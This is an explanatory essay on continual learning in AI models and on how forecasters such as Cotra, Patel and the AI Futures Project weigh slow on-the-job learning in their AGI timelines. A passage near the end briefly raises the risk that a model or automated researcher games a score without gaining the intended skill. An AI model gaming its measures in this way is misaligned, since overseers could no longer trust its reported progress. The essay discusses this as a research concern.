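Test-time training over long contexts needs no such questions, because the model trains on the text itself. As it reads a long document, it takes gradient steps to predict each part better, which stores a compressed version of the document in some of its weights. The method resembles the test-time training used on single ARC puzzles, except that the training data is whatever the model is reading. It counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the weight changes for later work.

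Google's Nested Learning (2025) builds several speeds of learning into one network. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, some parts change quickly to deal with the immediate context, others change slowly to capture stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Google's prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer at modeling language and answering common-sense questions, and beat some rival designs at finding details in long texts. None of these tests measured performance in a job, and Gabe Goodhart of IBM cautioned that the results do not solve forgetting.

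Asawa and colleagues similarly point out that researchers have mostly judged weight-update methods in general by how well a model predicts text, absorbs given facts or performs a new task after training on it. *Continual Learning Bench* has not tested these methods either, so there is no direct comparison on its tasks between weight updates and plain history or notes.

### Forgetting

When a neural network trains on something new, it can lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers described it in 1989, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still affects large language models.

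A network with two weights shows why. Its output is ax + bz, where x and z are the inputs and a and b are the weights. The old skill is to output 2 when x = 1 and z = 0, which the network has learned with a = 2 and b = 0. The new skill is to output 4 when x = 1 and z = 1, but the network currently outputs 2.

Half the squared error on the new example is ½(a + b − 4)². Its slope with respect to each weight is a + b − 4 = −2, so a gradient step at a rate of 0.5 raises each weight by 1. With a = 3 and b = 1, the network correctly answers 4 on the new example, but it now answers 3 instead of 2 on the old one. The weights a = 2 and b = 2 would have satisfied both examples. The update did not reach them because the new example contains no information about the old skill.

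There are three main kinds of remedy. With replay, the network keeps training on old examples alongside new ones, which would pull a back to 2 here. Regularization makes important weights harder to change. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017) would identify a as important to the old skill, so most of the change would fall on b. The third remedy adds new weights for the new skill and keeps the old ones fixed.

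Each remedy is harder to apply to a large model. Replay requires examples of everything the model should retain, regularization leaves the weights less room to change as skills accumulate, and added weights pile up unless the developer merges them. The developer also can't test every old skill after each update.

An agent also needs to discard some old knowledge. If the database switches from cents to dollars, an agent that keeps its old rule will give wrong answers. The system has to distinguish a rule that has changed from one that hasn't come up lately, and none of the three remedies does that by itself.

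Companies also have a commercial reason to leave weights fixed. Goodhart points out that customers trust a model because it behaves the same from day to day, but a model that kept learning could behave differently for each user. A mistaken note is also easier to find and delete than a mistaken change to millions of weights.

Developers have nevertheless been optimistic. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As of October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* reports that Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex learn from experience through memory and skill workflows, which store lessons outside the model's weights. Whether this is a satisfying solution depends on how much of a job an agent can learn from stored text.

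### Learning quickly or keeping what was learned

In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents with their full history in view still missed about three quarters or more of the possible improvement. Storage was therefore not the only problem, and the agents also failed to draw the right lessons from what they could see. But those models came out in April 2026 or earlier. By October, the leading agents were improving as much over a few attempts at an unfamiliar game as the best students did.

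For the best models, fast learning no longer looks like the main limit when a task is short and gives clear feedback. Over weeks, the harder part seems to be storing the right lessons, finding them when they apply and dropping them when they go out of date. Learning and storing lessons overlap, because an agent that writes a bad general rule in its notes has done both badly. The evidence for this view is also indirect. The tests that separate learning from prior skill cover at most 90 related problems, and the trials that last for weeks don't compare the agent with a fresh copy of itself.

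## How forecasts treat a skill that lags

Anyone who forecasts when AI will do most human work has to decide how much one weak ability matters. By late 2026, the best models could learn short, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but nobody had shown that they could build up knowledge of a job over months as an employee does. Forecasters can agree on these facts and still give very different dates.

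Forecasters commonly handle a lagging skill in four ways. They can treat it as a requirement for general AI, average it with the other skills, assume that other strengths will make up for it, or extend its own trend until it catches up.

Suppose a model scores 90% on eight skills and 10% on a ninth. The ordinary average is (8 × 90 + 10) / 9 ≈ 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the nine scores and takes the ninth root, is (0.9⁸ × 0.1)^(1/9) ≈ 71%. Someone who treats the ninth skill as a gate looks only at the minimum, 10%. The table shows how two kinds of progress would change these figures.

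| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight skills at 90%, one at 10% | 81% | 71% | 10% |
| The eight strong skills rise to 99% | 89% | 77% | 10% |
| The weak skill rises to 50% | 86% | 84% | 50% |

Further improving the strong skills raises the ordinary average more, while improving the weak one raises the geometric mean more. The minimum depends only on the weakest skill.

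A forecaster who expects other strengths to compensate for the lagging skill replaces its 10% score with the score the system can reach by another route. If a model learns new software slowly, but its developers can train it in advance on 80% of the programs it will meet, the ninth score is effectively at least 80% and the average is at least 89%. A forecaster who extends the trend instead has to assume a rate and a type of curve. A score of 10% that doubles every year reaches 80% in three years, while one that gains ten points a year takes seven.

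Requiring every skill also lowers the forecast probability quickly. If a forecaster requires nine skills and gives each an independent 90% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all nine will be ready is only 39% (0.9⁹). Skills tend to improve together, because better training helps many at once, so the true figure would be between 39% and 90%.

How a forecast should treat a lagging skill depends on whether something else can make up for it. A spellchecker can make up for bad spelling, but knowing more anatomy can't make up for a surgeon's unsteady hands. The disagreement about fast learning is largely about whether other abilities or tools can compensate for weakness in it.

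### An average that includes a zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities separately, each out of 10 points. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 0 for storing long-term memories. It got 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to learning a new task from a prompt.

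GPT-5's zero for lasting memory would make both its geometric mean and its minimum zero. With a simple average, a model with full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90% even if it forgot everything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues publish an average, but their argument is closer to the view that one weak ability can hold back the whole system. They compare AI to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that developers use very long contexts to hide the lack of lasting memory. The ten separate scores are more useful to a forecaster than the total, because they separate learning on the spot from remembering what was learned.

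### The cost of training a fast learner

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra started from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, then worked out how much computation it would take to train a model of similar size.

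The result depended heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience a model needs, on average, before the training process can tell whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is roughly the amount of data a person would take in during a second. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately whether it was right. A model that plays a long game and learns only at the end whether it won may need hours of play for one such lesson. The cost of training is roughly

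computation per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

If the other two quantities stay the same, a horizon of three hours costs 10,800 times as much as a horizon of one second.

Cotra thought that models with short horizons could do a lot of valuable work, especially if people broke long tasks into pieces. The main candidate for a task that needed a long horizon was efficient learning. To train this ability by meta-learning, developers would give a model many practice tasks, each of which required it to master a complex skill from scratch (such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics) and then apply it. Each task would count as a single data point, so without some clever shortcut the horizon would be about as long as a person takes, on average, to learn one of the skills.

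Cotra also thought that a model would probably need this ability to have a transformative impact. That raised the estimated horizon to a median of several hours, which made the estimated cost of training higher. The cost of training a model with this lagging skill therefore helped determine the report's forecast, which had a median of 2050 according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

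In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 35% chance of it by 2036. One of the main reasons was that Cotra's view of what the first transformative model had to do had changed, and meta-learning now seemed unnecessary. Cotra had not found much evidence that developers could train fast learners with less compute than the 2020 report assumed, or that machine learning could match people's efficiency without such training.

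In 2020, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, particularly in science. By 2022, automating most of AI research and engineering seemed enough to her, because faster AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest. For example, if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist and AI made it ten times as fast, the work would take only one year.

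AI research also seemed to Cotra to depend less on fast learning than other work does. People have written so much about programming and AI that a model can train on far more examples than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it may not have to learn many complex skills after training. Programmers divide code into small parts, which suits training with short horizons. A fairly simple model could also test thousands of small changes to a network's design or training method and keep those that worked. Cotra still expected AI to learn new skills much more efficiently one day, but probably only after less efficient coding models had greatly sped up AI research.

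Cotra had thus moved from treating the skill as something like a gate to treating it as a weakness that could be compensated for, and the change didn't depend on any progress in the skill itself. The two forecasts are hard to judge by their dates, because other assumptions also went wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later review that found Cotra had underestimated how quickly effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms) would grow. A forecaster who used Cotra's growth rates would have predicted too late a date even if they had got the lagging skill exactly right.

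In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Cotra again argued that developers could speed up AI research with models trained directly for it, even if those models were worse than people at transferring knowledge to new tasks. Erdil gave this weakness much more weight and saw it as a leading reason why AI would not speed up the economy or its own development very much. But all three agreed that they would expect transformative AI substantially sooner if an AI trained on one genre of video game very quickly learned to play another.

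GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to meeting that test but fall short because outsiders don't know which games OpenAI trained Astra on.

### Continual learning as a gate

In the June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel treated learning on the job as a requirement for automating most office work. Patel argued that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks fairly well but could not build up the context that makes an employee useful. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had disagreed, telling Patel that even if progress on the models themselves stalled, Bricken thought companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. In this view, practice on each task would make up for slow learning.

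Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could prepare a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as well as a person. Patel also expected the value of AI to jump once it could learn this way. Copies of a model could do many different jobs and pool what they learned, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once. A forecast that depends on a lagging skill can therefore predict change that comes later but more suddenly.

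Greenblatt's reply addresses where to set such a gate. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations and that the largest training runs would soon use about 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI learned as efficiently as the best people and used no more computation per lesson, developers could give it thousands of lifetimes of experience, and it would be far better than any person. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best human learners.

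A forecaster who waits for AI to match people's learning efficiency is waiting for something well beyond an ordinary employee. A useful threshold for office work would be much lower, such as AI learning a job well enough, at an acceptable cost, to replace a new hire.

According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei found it puzzling that models don't learn the way people do but thought it probably didn't matter. He placed in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and expected training on more data and practice environments to keep working. He also put a 90% chance on AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" existing within ten years.

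By November 2026, Patel thought that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. Patel no longer assumed that models must be able to learn on the job before they can automate AI research. But in the follow-up published that month, Patel said that models' lack of basic learning abilities still made them less productive, and named quick mastery of unfamiliar video games as one of the main ways people differ from current AI. Astra's results in September had already made that example doubtful, though those results cover small games with simple rules.

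### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a series of milestones. The first is Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is Superhuman AI Researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, when AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

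None of these milestones is a test of fast learning, so the skill affects the forecast only to the extent that it affects coding, research or the speed of progress. A model that learned slowly could still reach every milestone before the last if it was good enough at AI research. To reach the last one, it would also have to match experts at whatever fast learning their work requires.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. The forecasters dated it by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters then had to decide how long a horizon would be enough to replace the engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026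 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo lowered this requirement from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This change and faster growth in the horizons helped move his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Forecasters set the required horizon partly to allow for everything the tests leave out. A forecaster who thinks models will have trouble learning an unfamiliar codebase can require a longer horizon, and one who thinks general skill will make up for this can require a shorter one. The forecast doesn't list this learning skill separately, so readers can't easily tell how much the date depends on it.

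The shape of the trend matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the AI Futures Model's date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model treats software engineering and research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running) as a single skill, so it can't show one lagging behind the other.

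By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of this method, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

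Uplift already reflects a lagging skill, because it is smaller when engineers lose time because a model can't learn their codebase. But it can't show whether the weakness will matter more once AI has taken over everything else. The three forecasters combined uplift with other methods, and their overall medians for Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused most of the increase. The AI Futures Project converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. In its most aggressive forecast, from August, it had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

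The update's forecasters all now expected Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their simple extrapolations reached Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the runs of their full model that matched the new speed-up had a median of February 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi wrote that Lifland's own median for this milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than even.

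Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tests, so it provides very little evidence about whether models have become better at learning unfamiliar jobs.

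### Predictions about the ARC tests

Three predictions about the ARC tests can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2027 and later. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but GPT-6 Astra's results contradicted this within six months of the launch. It also expected leading models to learn games slowly and wastefully, but they mostly either understood a game or didn't.

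The second prediction concerns the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. After Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* admitted that such a score had not seemed possible. It gave reasons for expecting a ceiling. Typical testers solved only about half the tasks, and some tasks might have several equally valid answers, so even a perfect solver would sometimes pick the wrong one. It then predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. Claude Opus 5's 90.4% and the 2026 contest winner's 91.25% are consistent with that.

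The third prediction was right. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto said that extending the line on the chart would put scores near the maximum by the end of the year. Alberto was half joking, calling this something "the AI guys like to do", and still thought AGI was quite far away. Alberto also suspected that the next gains would depend less on intelligence than on helping the model keep track of its plans, which anticipated the effect of better memory.

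"Extending the line" can mean different things, however. GPT-5.5, released three months before Sol, scored 0.43%. These two scores lead to very different forecasts, depending on what a forecaster assumes will stay constant from one three-month period to the next.

| What stays constant | October 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The number of points gained | 15% | 23% |
| The factor by which the score grows | over 100% | over 100% |
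| The factor by which the odds grow | 62% | 97% |

The odds are the share of points scored divided by the share missed. They rose from 0.0043 to 0.085, a factor of about 20, and another factor of 20 gives odds of about 1.7, or 62%. This last curve came very close to Astra's September score with the Standard harness, but with only two data points, the match is partly luck. Astra scored almost 100% in the same month with the Provider Adapter, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of curve.

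Extrapolating from early ARC-AGI-1 scores would have produced a forecast that was wrong by decades. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and a straight line through those scores reaches 85% in 2088. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% in December 2024 because it used a new method that the earlier scores could not reflect.

Trends can also underestimate skills that aren't lagging. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

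These cases are good evidence against treating a low score as a lasting limit, but they are little help in predicting how fast the next gap will close. The three ARC predictions concern related tests from one organisation, and most of the results depended on models from the same few companies, so they are closer to one case than to three. Even if the three were independent and each gap had only a 50% chance of closing within a year, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three would do so.

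A famous test also attracts work on the skill it measures, and developers can use its scores to see which methods help. Skills without a good test don't get this attention. In an afternoon, a company can measure how quickly a model solves a new puzzle, but measuring whether an assistant has come to understand its employer is much harder. The record on ARC may therefore be a better guide to easily measured skills than to lagging skills in general.

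### Whether automated research would close the gap

Cotra's 2022 reasoning leads to the most important argument for discounting a lagging skill. Developers can train models directly for AI research, so the models may become excellent researchers while remaining slow to learn other work. If enough of them do years of research in months, they may find better learning methods that eliminate the lag. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Kokotajlo said that limitations such as data inefficiency would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated research. In an earlier reply to the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo said that a breakthrough in flexible learning that seems likely for 2032 might instead arrive later in the same year that AI takes over AI research.

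Patel found this convincing largely because of mathematics. By late 2026, models could solve famous problems, but there was little evidence that they could ask powerful new questions or start new fields. Patel argued that this weakness matters less in AI research because an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works, while mathematicians want to understand their subject, which takes more than proving conjectures. Patel also cited Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

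Improvements in AI methods also tend to be useful outside the area they were developed for. Patel's examples in the follow-up are the transformer, which researchers invented for translation, and reasoning models, which they first developed on school mathematics and simple code. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would improve nearly every ability, including those that started out weak.

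Patel discussed Cindy Wu's objection that much of the difficulty lies in defining the right measure. Researchers need data and practice environments to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. But in the Witness experiment, practice on puzzle games taught the small model more about playing by known rules than about discovering new ones. An automated researcher that optimized a game score could produce the same weakness on a much larger scale.

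Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a different objection, that METR's report measured only the pace of AI research at Anthropic. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research but think that expertise in other fields requires data from those fields, so the report gives them no reason to change their minds about other fields. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it, and also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

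In 2022, one commenter objected to Cotra's update, arguing that AI research depends on large experiments, which don't need less computing power just because more researchers are available to plan them. Erdil's longer forecast, with a median of 2040 for full automation, rests more on a similar doubt than on any slowness at learning new games. In the debate hosted by Patel, Erdil questioned whether better AI could keep finding much more efficient uses for a fixed supply of computing power and data. He gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

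Others doubt that the speed-up will reach the right kind of research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years. That would make it much easier to try new designs, but Lambert doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts already overestimate what AI does inside AI companies. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

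The objections about data and computing power are weaker for fast in-context adaptation than for most abilities. Programs can easily generate unfamiliar games and score them automatically, and each experiment takes only hours, so automated researchers could run many of them. If they can improve any ability quickly, this should be among the first.

Learning a job over months is a harder target. To find out whether an assistant serves a particular employer better after six months, researchers must either wait six months or use a simulation good enough to replace the wait. The employer's reactions are also the kind of outside data Tadepalli has in mind. Automated research could therefore close the gap in quick learning well before the gap in lasting learning.
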